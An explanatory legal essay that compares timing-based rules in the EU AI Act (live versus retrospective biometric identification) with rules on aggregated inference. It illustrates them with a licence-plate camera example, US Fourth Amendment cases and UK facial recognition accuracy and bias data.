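# Should AI Rules Turn on When a System Is Used or on What Its Combined Analyses Reveal?

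## Two ways to draw a legal line around an AI capability

Laws on surveillance and artificial intelligence (AI) allow some uses of a system freely, require permission for others and ban the rest. Lawmakers and judges have two main ways to draw these lines. A timing rule depends on when the analysis happens. It limits live use, in which software analyses data as a sensor captures it or without significant delay, more strictly than retrospective use, in which software analyses data captured and stored earlier. A rule about combined analysis depends on what an operator learns by putting many pieces of data together, however harmless each piece is and whenever the analysis happens.

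Suppose a city runs 200 roadside cameras and stores 30 days of their footage. Software reads the licence plate of each passing car and records it with the time and place. If 5,000 cars pass each camera a day, the city holds 30 million sightings, including 180 of a resident who drives past six cameras a day. The city can use this system in three ways.

- **Use A.** Software compares each plate, as the camera reads it, with a watch list of wanted cars, and alerts police the moment one of them passes.
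- **Use B.** An officer types in one plate and retrieves that car's movements over the past 30 days.
- **Use C.** Every night, software builds a profile of every driver by joining the stored sightings to data that the city has purchased, such as shopping records and address histories.

Police already do A and B. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* (2025) regulates Use A as "notification" and Use B as "query". Use C is hypothetical, but not far-fetched. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool*, which drew on leaked slides, chats and audio, reported that the camera company Flock Safety was building a product called Nova. It would let police "jump from LPR [licence plate reader] to person" using people-lookup tools and data brokers, which are firms that sell personal information.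 Flock Safety replied in *Correcting the Record* (2025) that Nova would not supply data from breaches and that it consolidates data an agency already has access to and uses, although the same post lists public records and open-source intelligence among the data Flock itself will supply. As the company describes it, Nova consults its sources when an officer needs them, whereas Use C profiles everybody unasked. Still, already having access to every source is a complete defence if the law regulates each source separately, but no defence if it regulates the combination.

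A timing rule covers only Use A. Police would need permission to learn that a wanted car is at one junction now, but not to learn where a car spent the past month or to profile every driver in the city, because Uses B and C run on stored data. The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line for face recognition. It generally bars police from identifying people live in public places and treats identification from recordings separately, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. The ban would not cover a plate alert, because the Act's definition of remote biometric identification, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, covers systems that identify people by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

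A rule about combined analysis covers Use C and perhaps Use B. Its wording needs care because Use A also joins two sets of data, the sighting and the watch list, so a ban on any joining of data would cover all three uses. Use C differs from the others in how much the joined data reveals.

### Inference and capability

An inference is a conclusion about a person that someone can work out from data that does not state it. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, gives an example from a 2024 study in which researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-4 a Reddit post. The writer complained of getting stuck at an intersection while "waiting for a hook turn" but named no city. GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

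An aggregated inference needs several pieces of evidence that support it together, though none supports it alone. Suppose a camera stands near a kidney clinic. One sighting of a car on that street means very little, since the driver may have been buying bread. A dozen sightings in a month, always on the same three weekdays at the same hour, suggest a patient on dialysis. Adding a purchased record of special dietary products would make that nearly certain.

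Use A produces no such inference, because it only tells police the location of a car they were already looking for. Use B is harder to classify. Its 180 sightings, in order, will usually show where the driver sleeps, works and spends Sunday mornings, which no single sighting does. That is an aggregated inference under the definition just given, so the better view is that a rule of this kind covers Use B in principle, even though the officer looked up entries under one plate, all from the same cameras, and did not combine them with other data. The difficulty is deciding how many sightings are enough, because the definition sets no number.

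A capability is what an operator can find out or do with a system and the data it can reach, whether or not the operator does it. The example city can carry out Use B on every driver once it has stored a month of footage, even if its officers run three queries a year. Forbidding most queries limits how the city uses this capability, while deleting the footage removes it. Ogbogu wants regulation to follow capability in this sense. He wants organisations that deploy large AI models to audit which sensitive traits the models can infer from ordinary conversations, because rights to correct or delete a record do little when a model holds no separate record.

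### Five points at which lawmakers can intervene

In the example city, data is collected, stored, joined, analyzed and acted on, and lawmakers can place a rule at any of these steps. Virginia's statute has provisions for nearly all of them.

Rules on collection govern whether a city may put up cameras and what kind. Virginia police may use only systems that a state purchasing office has approved, and the vendor must certify, among other things, that its system can delete data and log who looked at what. Rules on storage usually set a deadline for deleting data. Virginia's is 21 days, with an exception for data that belongs to a continuing investigation or court case. The example city would violate that limit, and if it complied, Use B would reach back 21 days instead of 30.

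Joining combines separate sources into one. The Virginia statute forbids police to pass plate data to the databases of other states, federal agencies or private companies, which keeps the city's sightings out of profiles that others build. It has no matching provision on data that police bring in, such as the purchased data in Use C.

Rules on analysis govern what questions an operator may ask of the data. In Virginia, an officer may query the system for a criminal investigation that rests on reasonable suspicion, or for an active case about a missing person or human trafficking. The officer must record the purpose each time but does not need a judge's approval. Police may also receive live alerts about missing people, people with outstanding warrants, trafficking, and stolen cars or plates. These limits would bar Use C without any rule about combined analysis, because a nightly profile of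 every driver relates to no particular investigation. They would not, however, stop an officer with reasonable suspicion about one driver from combining that driver's sightings with purchased data.

Finally, lawmakers can regulate how people act on the result. In Virginia, for example, an officer who receives an alert must confirm that the plate or the car matches the database entry, or find independent grounds for suspicion, before stopping the car.

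An early rule depends less on the good conduct of officers, because they cannot misuse footage that does not exist. But it also prevents some useful police work, since a city that stores nothing cannot trace a kidnapper's car back through the previous week. Late rules preserve such uses and rely on logs, audits and penalties. Virginia has all of these, including criminal liability for deliberate misuse and a bar on the prosecution's use of evidence that police obtained outside the permitted purposes.

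A rule about when a system may be used applies at the analysis stage. A rule about combined analysis can also apply there, by limiting the inferences an operator may draw, or one step earlier, by limiting the joining of data.

### Searches and warrants in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, and courts first have to decide whether what the police did was a "search". Police generally need a warrant for a search, with exceptions for emergencies, but the amendment places no limit on conduct that is not a search. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phone location records, restates the two ways a search can occur. Officers may physically intrude on private property to obtain information, or they may intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

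The privacy test comes from the Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth that Katz was using to pass on betting information. The lower court found no violation because nobody had entered the booth. The Supreme Court disagreed because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". The government had argued that the booth was partly glass, so passers-by could see Katz inside. The justices answered that he had meant to keep out "the uninvited ear", not the eye. A person can therefore be protected from one kind of observation while exposed to another in the same place.

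Justice Harlan's concurrence stated the test that courts still use. The person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Critics find the second requirement unclear. In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision, Justice Gorsuch complained that nobody knows whether it concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect.

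*Katz* also left unprotected whatever a person knowingly exposes to the public. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a hidden radio beeper to help them tail a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The justices held that this was not a search because a car on a public road is in plain view, but added that different principles might apply to more sweeping surveillance. On this reasoning, neither Use A nor any single sighting in Use B is a search. Under the mosaic theory, however, a series of acts can count as a search even if each is lawful alone, so the 180 sightings in Use B might together be a search.

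To get a warrant, officers must show a neutral magistrate, under oath and before the search, that they have probable cause. The warrant must specifically describe the place to search and the things to seize. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026), probable cause means roughly a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in that place. This is a higher standard than reasonable suspicion, but it does not require that finding evidence be more likely than not. Courts typically exclude evidence from an unlawful search, unless officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later proved defective.

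An officer could write a sound warrant application for Use B, stating for example that the car left the scene of two robberies and that the city's stored data probably shows where it went next. It is hard to see how anyone could write one for Use C, which starts with no crime and no suspect. If a court held that Use C was a search, the city would in practice have to stop it.

### Information that a company already holds

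The government has a further argument for the purchased half of Use C, which comes from companies. Under the third-party doctrine, which rests on two cases from the 1970s, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company or anyone else.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Mitch Miller had no legitimate expectation of privacy in his banks' records of his accounts. After firemen found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a burning warehouse he rented in Georgia, Treasury agents served subpoenas on two banks where he had accounts. Unlike search warrants, subpoenas for documents do not need a judge's prior approval. The banks handed over copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The majority reasoned that the records belonged to the banks, and that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will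 pass on what it learns, even if he expected it to use the information only for a limited purpose.

The Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended the reasoning to telephones. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a Baltimore woman and then making threatening calls to her. Without a warrant, they had the telephone company install a pen register, which records the numbers a person dials but not the conversations. It recorded a call from Smith's home to hers. The majority held that this was not a search because callers know they must give the company the number.

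Two dissents in *Smith* anticipated this dispute. Justice Stewart doubted that anyone would want the world to see a list of the numbers they had called, because the list could reveal the most intimate details of their life. He was making an argument about aggregation years before anyone could buy such lists in bulk. Justice Marshall objected that people who cannot manage without a telephone do not choose the risk of surveillance, and that giving a company some facts for one purpose does not mean agreeing to their release for every other purpose.

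The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine, refusing in 2018 and again in *Chatrie* to apply it to phone location records, which it considered far more revealing than bank slips and not truly "shared" in the ordinary sense. *Miller* and *Smith* remain the starting point for shopping records and the like. The city's cameras record only what drivers expose on public streets. Each of Use C's sources, considered separately, may therefore contain nothing that the Fourth Amendment protects, even though Use C's product is the most revealing of the three uses. Neither *Miller* nor *Smith* supplies a test for combining the sources.

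European Union law has no such threshold question. The General Data Protection Regulation sets conditions on collecting, storing, retrieving, using and combining personal data, all of which its *General provisions* count as "processing". A parallel directive for police does the same, and its article on *Lawfulness of processing* permits only processing that is necessary for a police task and provided for by law. The AI Act, a separate statute on AI systems, adds bans and duties for particular uses.

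## How the EU AI Act separates live from retrospective identification

The AI Act's identification rules cover identifying people by their bodies, not by their licence plates, so they do not yet apply to the example city. Suppose the city is in the European Union and adds face recognition to its 200 cameras. Police could then compare every passing face with a watch list (Use A) or search 30 days of footage for one person's face (Use B). Software could also name everybody in the day's footage each night, which would supply the data for Use C. The Act calls live identification "real-time" and regulates it in Article 5. It calls retrospective identification "post" and regulates it in Article 26(10).

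### Where live use ends

Article 3 defines both kinds of system, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definitions as they stand after the July 2026 changes. A remote biometric identification system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. It is live if capture, comparison and identification "all occur without a significant delay", and the definition also covers "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". Any other remote biometric identification system is retrospective.

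Under paragraph 17 of the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 17*), live use involves "live" or "near-live" material, such as a video feed. Retrospective use involves pictures or footage that existed before anyone applied the system to the people in them, and the comparison happens only after a significant delay. Under the recital, an operator cannot avoid the rules on live use by adding a minor delay.

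Neither text gives a figure for how long the delay must be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, leave the matter to case-by-case assessment but offer a rule of thumb that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the system captured their data. If software checks the faces of concertgoers as they enter, the use is live. If an incident happens and, after the concert, police run the software on video of people entering, the use is retrospective.

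The Commission observes that the devices for live and retrospective identification are increasingly identical, which leaves timing as the only difference. The example city could therefore use the same cameras for live identification at noon and retrospective identification at midnight.

The rule of thumb is hard to reconcile with the clause against evasion. A pedestrian crosses a street camera's field of view in perhaps 20 seconds. If "the place" means that stretch of pavement, software that waited one minute would always count as retrospective, although police could still catch the person at the next corner. A programmed one-minute pause is the kind of minor delay that recital 17 rules out. It makes more sense to read "place" broadly and to rely on another remark in the guidelines, that live systems let users react quickly and track people's movements. On that reading, a match is live if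 it still lets officers intercept somebody nearby.

Under the guidelines, an officer who covertly photographs someone with a phone and immediately submits the picture to a database may be breaking the ban on live use, depending on the circumstances. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines are non-binding and authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

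### What the ban covers

The ban in Article 5(1)(h) covers only the live use of remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Selling such a system remains lawful. If any condition of the ban is missing, the system normally falls into the Act's "high-risk" category. High-risk systems are legal but carry duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

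A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. Shops, stations, stadiums and parks qualify. Prisons, border checkpoints, websites and workplaces with entry control generally do not. An airport's common areas qualify, but its passport control does not.

The system must also work without the active involvement of the people it identifies. The Commission considers this condition met when officers' body cameras indiscriminately film a demonstration of hundreds of people. It does not consider it met when passengers step up to a scanner at a metro gate, or when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. Following an unnamed suspect through a crowd can also count as identification, because one of the exceptions to the ban mentions locating suspects.

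The European Commission's *Recital 32* page gives the legislature's reasons. Live identification can affect the private life of much of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling. Errors can produce biased results, and the immediate effect leaves little opportunity for checks or corrections. Critics dispute that these reasons apply only to live use.

### The three exceptions

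Police may use live identification where it is "strictly necessary" for one of three objectives. One is to find missing people or specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. For example, if a kidnapper is probably moving a child by car, police may search for the child's face, but they must define the area and duration of the search.

Another objective is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat, present or foreseeable, of a terrorist attack. The Commission gives the example of a man running around a park with a knife, looking for people to attack and shouting extremist slogans.

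Police may also locate or identify a suspect in a serious crime. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years' detention under national law and be one of the 16 listed in the Act's Annex II. The list includes terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime, but not shoplifting. The offences have no common European definition. As Verfassungsblog points out, some member states treat lack of consent as an element of rape and others do not, so a deployment that is lawful in one country may be illegal in another.

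The exception for suspects is too narrow to cover a general watch list. In one of the Commission's examples, police film people at the entrances to a city festival and compare them with the faces of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. This is illegal, partly because many sexual offences are missing from Annex II and partly because police may not scan a crowd in the hope of finding anyone who is wanted. The scan could be legal if officers had a photograph of one man, a European Arrest Warrant against him for drug trafficking, and reason to believe that he would attend. On the Commission's view, the face-recognition counterpart of Use A is illegal in its usual form, with a standing list and a permanent camera, even if everybody on the list is a murder suspect.

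### Permission for live use

Police cannot use the exceptions to the ban on live identification until their member state passes a law adopting them. A state may adopt all, some or none of the exceptions. Its law must specify the offences covered and the rules for authorisation, supervision and reporting, and the state must notify the Commission of these rules within 30 days of adopting them.

Where the law exists, a police force must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of an EU database, though in an emergency it can register later. Each use then needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. The court or authority must find, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, its area and the people it targets are limited to what is strictly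 necessary. The Commission adds that the area should not normally be a whole city, which would rule out switching on all 200 of the example city's cameras for an ordinary search.

In an urgent case, police may begin live identification without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this exception applies only where obtaining permission beforehand was "effectively and objectively impossible". If the authority refuses, police must stop immediately and delete the data and all results.

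Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", but they do not always need to know whom they are looking for. If they learn that a terrorist group plans an attack at a particular time and place, they may compare faces there with a database of the group's members without knowing which of them will carry it out.

A match alone cannot justify an arrest or any other decision with an adverse legal effect. Under the Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems, as Future of Privacy Forum describes them, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. Police must also report each use to the national data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Both authorities send annual reports to the Commission, which also publishes its own.

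### Rules for identifying people from recordings

The Act presumes that live identification by police is unlawful, but Article 26(10) allows retrospective identification if police meet certain conditions, and does not limit it to a list of serious crimes. (Osborne Clarke also reproduces the provision as it sits in the amended Act.)

When investigators use a retrospective system in a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of an offence, they must request authorisation beforehand, or "without undue delay and no later than 48 hours". The article does not state when the 48 hours begin, although Verfassungsblog counts them from the use. Police do not have to show urgency to delay the request. Authorisation comes from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. Verfassungsblog describes these as the same authorities that approve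 live use, but the word "independent" appears only in the rules on live use. A member state might therefore give the task to a body closer to the police, as long as a court can review its decisions. If the authority refuses, police must stop using the system and delete the personal data linked to that use.

Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. For example, an officer might run a thief's face from a shop camera through a police database the day after the theft to get a name. The footage presumably counts as such a fact, so the officer needs no authorisation, although a live search for the same shoplifter would be illegal. Tracing the named suspect through a month of footage from the city's 200 cameras would need authorisation because it is a targeted search for a suspect.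 The Act has no general rule on aggregation, but it does require authorisation for this counterpart of Use B, which reveals far more about a person's life than a name does.

Every use must also be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. Police may never use such a system "in an untargeted way", without any link to a criminal offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence that is present or foreseeable, or the search for a specific missing person. Article 26(10) would therefore forbid identifying everyone in the city's footage every night, because that has no such link.

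The article is harder to apply when the link to an offence is thin. Suppose somebody breaks a window during a march of 5,000 people and police want to identify all the marchers from the recording. Under the natural reading of "strictly necessary", police would look for the window-breaker and leave the other marchers unnamed, although one could read the article as requiring only a link to an offence. Recital 95, as published on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, supports the natural reading. Under it, police should target retrospective identification by individual, place and period, and use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. The searches should not lead to "indiscriminate surveillance". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create duties by themselves.

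Recital 95 contains a second clause against evasion, under which the conditions for retrospective use must not become a way round the ban on live use. Recital 17 deals with short delays, while recital 95 covers significant ones. Suppose police record everyone at the festival, wait until the gates have closed, and then compare all the faces with their list of wanted people. The delay makes this retrospective, and each wanted person provides a link to some offence. But the police would still get the result that the ban prevented earlier in the day, so the recital gives a court good reason to hold the search unlawful.

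Police must document each retrospective use in the relevant file, show that documentation to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request, and submit annual reports. They do not have to notify anyone of each use. As with live identification, no decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output, and member states may pass stricter laws.

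### Who is outside the ban

The ban depends on the purpose of the identification, not on who operates the camera. Under the Act, law enforcement includes work that others do on behalf of the police. The Commission's example is a public transport company that provides security at the police's request and under their instructions and supervision. A bank or shop that looks for fraudsters or thieves on its own behalf is outside the ban, even if it runs the same software live in a public place.

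Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification only when it is used for law enforcement. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), by the civil-liberties network EDRi, claims that the Act already prohibits its use by anyone other than the police, but the article's wording does not support this. The article leaves other purposes to Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Article 9 can still be a serious obstacle. Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Dutch data protection authority, in proceedings over the face-search company Clearview AI, rejected an alleged third-party interest in fighting crime as a legal basis for processing biometric data.

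The ban also does not cover some public bodies. In some countries, searching for a vulnerable missing person is an administrative matter rather than a police investigation, so the General Data Protection Regulation applies instead. The Act as a whole excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a contractor. It also excludes authorities of non-EU countries that use AI under law-enforcement cooperation agreements with the EU or its members, if they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

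### The timetable

The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on retrospective use have not yet taken effect. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Article 26(10) was postponed along with the other high-risk duties. For the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, the amended Article 113 sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 26 is in Section 3, and the amended article doesn't exempt paragraph 10. The postponement also covers the two-person check, which is in Section 2. The fundamental rights assessment is in Section 3 as well, but Article 5 separately makes it a condition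 of live use, and the Commission advised police to carry it out before the high-risk duties began.

Some police forces may have even longer to comply. Under Article 111(2), as rewritten by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, operators of high-risk systems already in service on the start date face the Act's duties only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The Act's definition of "operator" includes the body that uses a system, so the grace period, as worded, extends to Article 26(10). Recital 39 of the amending regulation adds that the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market or entered service. A force could apparently install another copy of an old model in 2028 and have until August 2030 to comply. The grace period does not affect the ban on live use.

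Until these duties start, the main limit on retrospective police use is the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police. Under Article 10, as the Future of Privacy Forum summarises it, police may process biometric data to identify a person only where this is strictly necessary and national law authorises it. Verfassungsblog reported in December 2024 that many member states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had merely copied Article 10 into their own statutes. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers such a copy too imprecise to serve as a legal basis. Retrospective face searches by police are therefore already open to challenge in countries with no more specific law.

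EDRi reached a similar practical result with a different argument, that retrospective police use is effectively banned until member states bring their laws into line with the AI Act. Unlike the rules on live use, Article 26(10) contains no such requirement, so the argument from the directive is stronger. That argument will also still hold after December 2027, because Article 26(10) applies without prejudice to the directive.

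Article 5(1)(e) already bans using AI to build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security-camera footage, regardless of when the identification takes place. The example city could not turn its 30 days of recordings into a reference database of everyone who walked past.

The table compares the two sets of rules as they apply to police in public places.

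| | Live use | Retrospective use |
|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2) to 5(7) | Article 26(10) |
| Starting point | Illegal, with three exceptions | Legal, with conditions |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027; for some existing systems, as late as 2 August 2030 |
| National law | Necessary before police can use any exception | Not a condition in the AI Act, but the Law Enforcement Directive requires a legal basis |
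| Crimes | For suspects, 16 listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises | A court or independent administrative authority | A court or administrative authority subject to judicial review |
| Late requests | Within 24 hours, only in urgent cases | Within 48 hours, without any need to show urgency |
| Exempt from authorisation | Nothing | Initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence |
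| Targeting | A specifically targeted individual, with limits on time, area and people | A link to an offence, proceedings, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person; strict necessity |
| After a refusal | Stop; delete all data and results | Stop; delete the linked personal data |
| Telling regulators | Notice of each use, plus annual reports | Records on request, plus annual reports |

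## Arguments for and against a rule based on timing

The AI Act's distinction between live identification and identification from recordings makes sense only if live identification is worse for the public. Recital 32 of the Act gives three reasons to think it is. Live use scans everyone present and leaves police little time to correct errors before they act. It also makes people feel constantly watched, which deters them from assembling. A time-based line is also easy to apply, which would be a practical advantage even if the other reasons were weak.

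Much of the evidence comes from the United Kingdom, which has no ban like the EU's and where police use both kinds of identification heavily.

### Scanning everyone present

A live system has to examine every passing face to find the few on its watch list. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024. Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough during their first use of the technology (Elworthy, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*, 2026). In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people, and nearly all of the others had given police no reason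 to look at them. A retrospective search, by contrast, usually starts with a crime and a picture of one suspect.

The best reply is that the number of people scanned depends on how police set up the search, not on when they run it. CDT Europe's *The Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition AI Tech in Policing* (2023), a digital-rights group's briefing on the draft AI Act, called the distinction between live and retrospective use "arbitrary". Police could stockpile images of faces and identify the people later. With either kind of use, they could name everyone at a political protest without suspecting any of them of a crime.

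CDT Europe wanted the rules to depend on whether a scan is untargeted or targeted. An untargeted scan checks all the faces in a video against a watch list or database, and it can run the next day on everyone who walked past a camera. A targeted scan looks for a match to one person's picture in a database. CDT Europe wanted to ban police from untargeted scanning and require a court's permission for targeted scanning.

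This is a good objection to a rule based only on timing, but it is weaker against the Act as adopted, because Article 26(10) will forbid untargeted retrospective use by police. The line CDT Europe draws is also hard to apply to Use B. Searching 30 days of footage for one face sounds targeted because the officer is looking for one person, but the software must examine every face in the footage. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) argues more generally that remote identification compares many people with many people, even if police want only one of them. On that view, a search of a month's recordings from 200 cameras scans far more people than one live camera in an afternoon.

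The two kinds of use also differ in the data they keep. The live software that British police use does not keep the biometric data of people who do not match, according to Gikay (2023), a legal scholar at Brunel University London who defends regulated live use. A passer-by whose data is not kept has arguably lost less privacy than one whose face stays in an archive that police can search again.

### The feeling of being watched

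People may stay away from a demonstration if they know police can name them as they march. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, said live facial recognition risks making London feel like an "open prison". Some people who oppose a ban share the concern. Brunel University's *Do not ban but regulate police use of live facial recognition*, which summarises Gikay's proposals, includes guidance that would keep the technology away from protests and other political events.

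EDRi denies that this fear depends on timing. It sees "no salient difference" in human-rights terms between live and retrospective identification, because people do not feel freer when the authorities have more time to review the footage. It adds that retrospective processing can do more harm, because recordings can show where people went and whom they met over weeks, months or years. This could frighten off a journalist's source or someone seeking healthcare or legal advice. Verfassungsblog likewise argues that retrospective systems may be more invasive, since they draw on more data and have more time to process it.

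*The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) warns that police could return to footage of a protest several years later, when one of the marchers has become a political opponent. Someone deciding whether to march can see a police van with cameras on its roof and go home, but they cannot know who will control the recording in five years or what that person will want it for. A recording remains a risk until somebody deletes it, whereas the risk from live use mostly ends with the deployment.

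Live identification can reveal where somebody is now, which recordings cannot, so police can use it to stop a person on the way to a march. EDRi's argument therefore shows that retrospective use can deter people at least as much as live use, but not that the two do the same thing. Neither side bases its case on counts of people who stayed at home, so the comparison of deterrent effects depends on what a reasonable person would fear.

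### Time to correct errors

When a live system flags someone, officers may have less than a minute to decide whether to stop that person, while an investigator working from a recording has time to compare photographs, check an alibi and ask a colleague. Gikay (2023), in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, accepts that instant matching creates this pressure, but answers that in London and South Wales an officer on the street reviews each alert and may decide not to approach the person.

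Another reply is that live errors can be easier to correct, because the wrongly matched person is present and can often settle the matter by showing identification. In a retrospective error, the person is absent and may know nothing about it until police have a warrant. Nijeer Parks, a Black American whom police in New Jersey jailed for about ten days, was wrongly matched in a retrospective search. According to his civil complaint, as Gikay summarises it, Parks learned of the warrant and went to the police station voluntarily to clear his name. It says officers interrogated him coercively, put him in solitary confinement, and ignored his alibi and DNA and fingerprint evidence that did not match. Gikay blames police misconduct more than the technology. Even so, the officers had plenty of time to correct the error and did not do so.

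#### An example with invented numbers

The expected number of false matches is the number of searches times the size of the database times the false-match rate, which is the chance that software wrongly matches pictures of two different people. Suppose this rate is one in a billion for both kinds of use.

A live deployment that scans 50,000 faces against a watch list of 15,000 people makes 750 million comparisons. At a rate of one false match per billion comparisons, the expected number of false matches is 0.75. For retrospective searches, Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that UK police run about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million custody images (photographs of people police have detained) in the Police National Database. At the same rate, those 475 billion or so monthly comparisons would produce about 475 expected false matches.

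Comparing a full year of each is fairer than comparing one day in one town with a month of national searches, and it gives a similar result. On the same assumptions, the 4.6 million faces that live cameras scanned in 2024 would produce 69 false matches. The 252,798 retrospective searches that POST counts for that year would produce about 4,800 if each covered all 19 million images. The size of the database accounts for the gap. The formula does not include time, so a live search of 19 million images would be just as prone to error as a retrospective one.

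The calculation leaves out most of what happens after a false match. In a retrospective search, a false match adds a name to a list of candidates, which a trained operator and then an investigator should review. The Home Office states that police treat the results as intelligence and must always look for corroboration. A false live alert may send an officer to the wrong person within seconds. The calculation also uses the same error rate for both systems, although they use different algorithms and police choose how strict to make each one.

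The groups at risk also differ, since live errors affect people who happen to walk past, while retrospective errors affect people whose pictures are in the database because police have detained them before.

### Tests of the UK's retrospective system

In December 2025 the UK government published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, an independent test of the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the national database. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In some searches the volunteer's picture was in the database. In others it was not, so any person the software returned was a false match.

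The software scores how similar two faces are and returns a candidate only if the score meets a threshold. The table shows the percentage of searches that returned at least one wrong person when the right person was absent. The last row shows how often the software found the right person when present.

| | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
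| White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches with a Black volunteer's picture were more than 100 times as likely to return the wrong person as searches with a white volunteer's picture. Searches with white volunteers' pictures produced very few errors, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The photographs were of good quality, unlike much security footage.

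The strictest setting removed all false matches but missed about one person in twelve. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Home Office reports that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

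These results suggest that the invented rate of one in a billion is too low. An error in 2.7% of searches of 180,000 images implies roughly one false match in 6.6 million comparisons. At that rate, 25,000 searches of 19 million images would return about 72,000 wrong candidates a month. The real number is probably lower, because the test database held equal numbers from each ethnic group, while white men, for whom the software made the fewest errors, account for more than two-thirds of the arrests in figures the laboratory cites. Even so, it is unlikely to be anywhere near the 475 implied by the invented rate.

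The extra time available in retrospective work may encourage looser settings, because an investigator with a week to review results can tolerate a longer list of candidates than officers on a street, who cannot chase a false alert every few minutes. Whether the public is safer then depends on how carefully people check the list.

In a November 2026 report on retrospective facial recognition, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) found that some investigators did not check matches carefully enough and warned of wrongful arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and some made too few other enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, over-reliance on a match led to inappropriate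 action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it of the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

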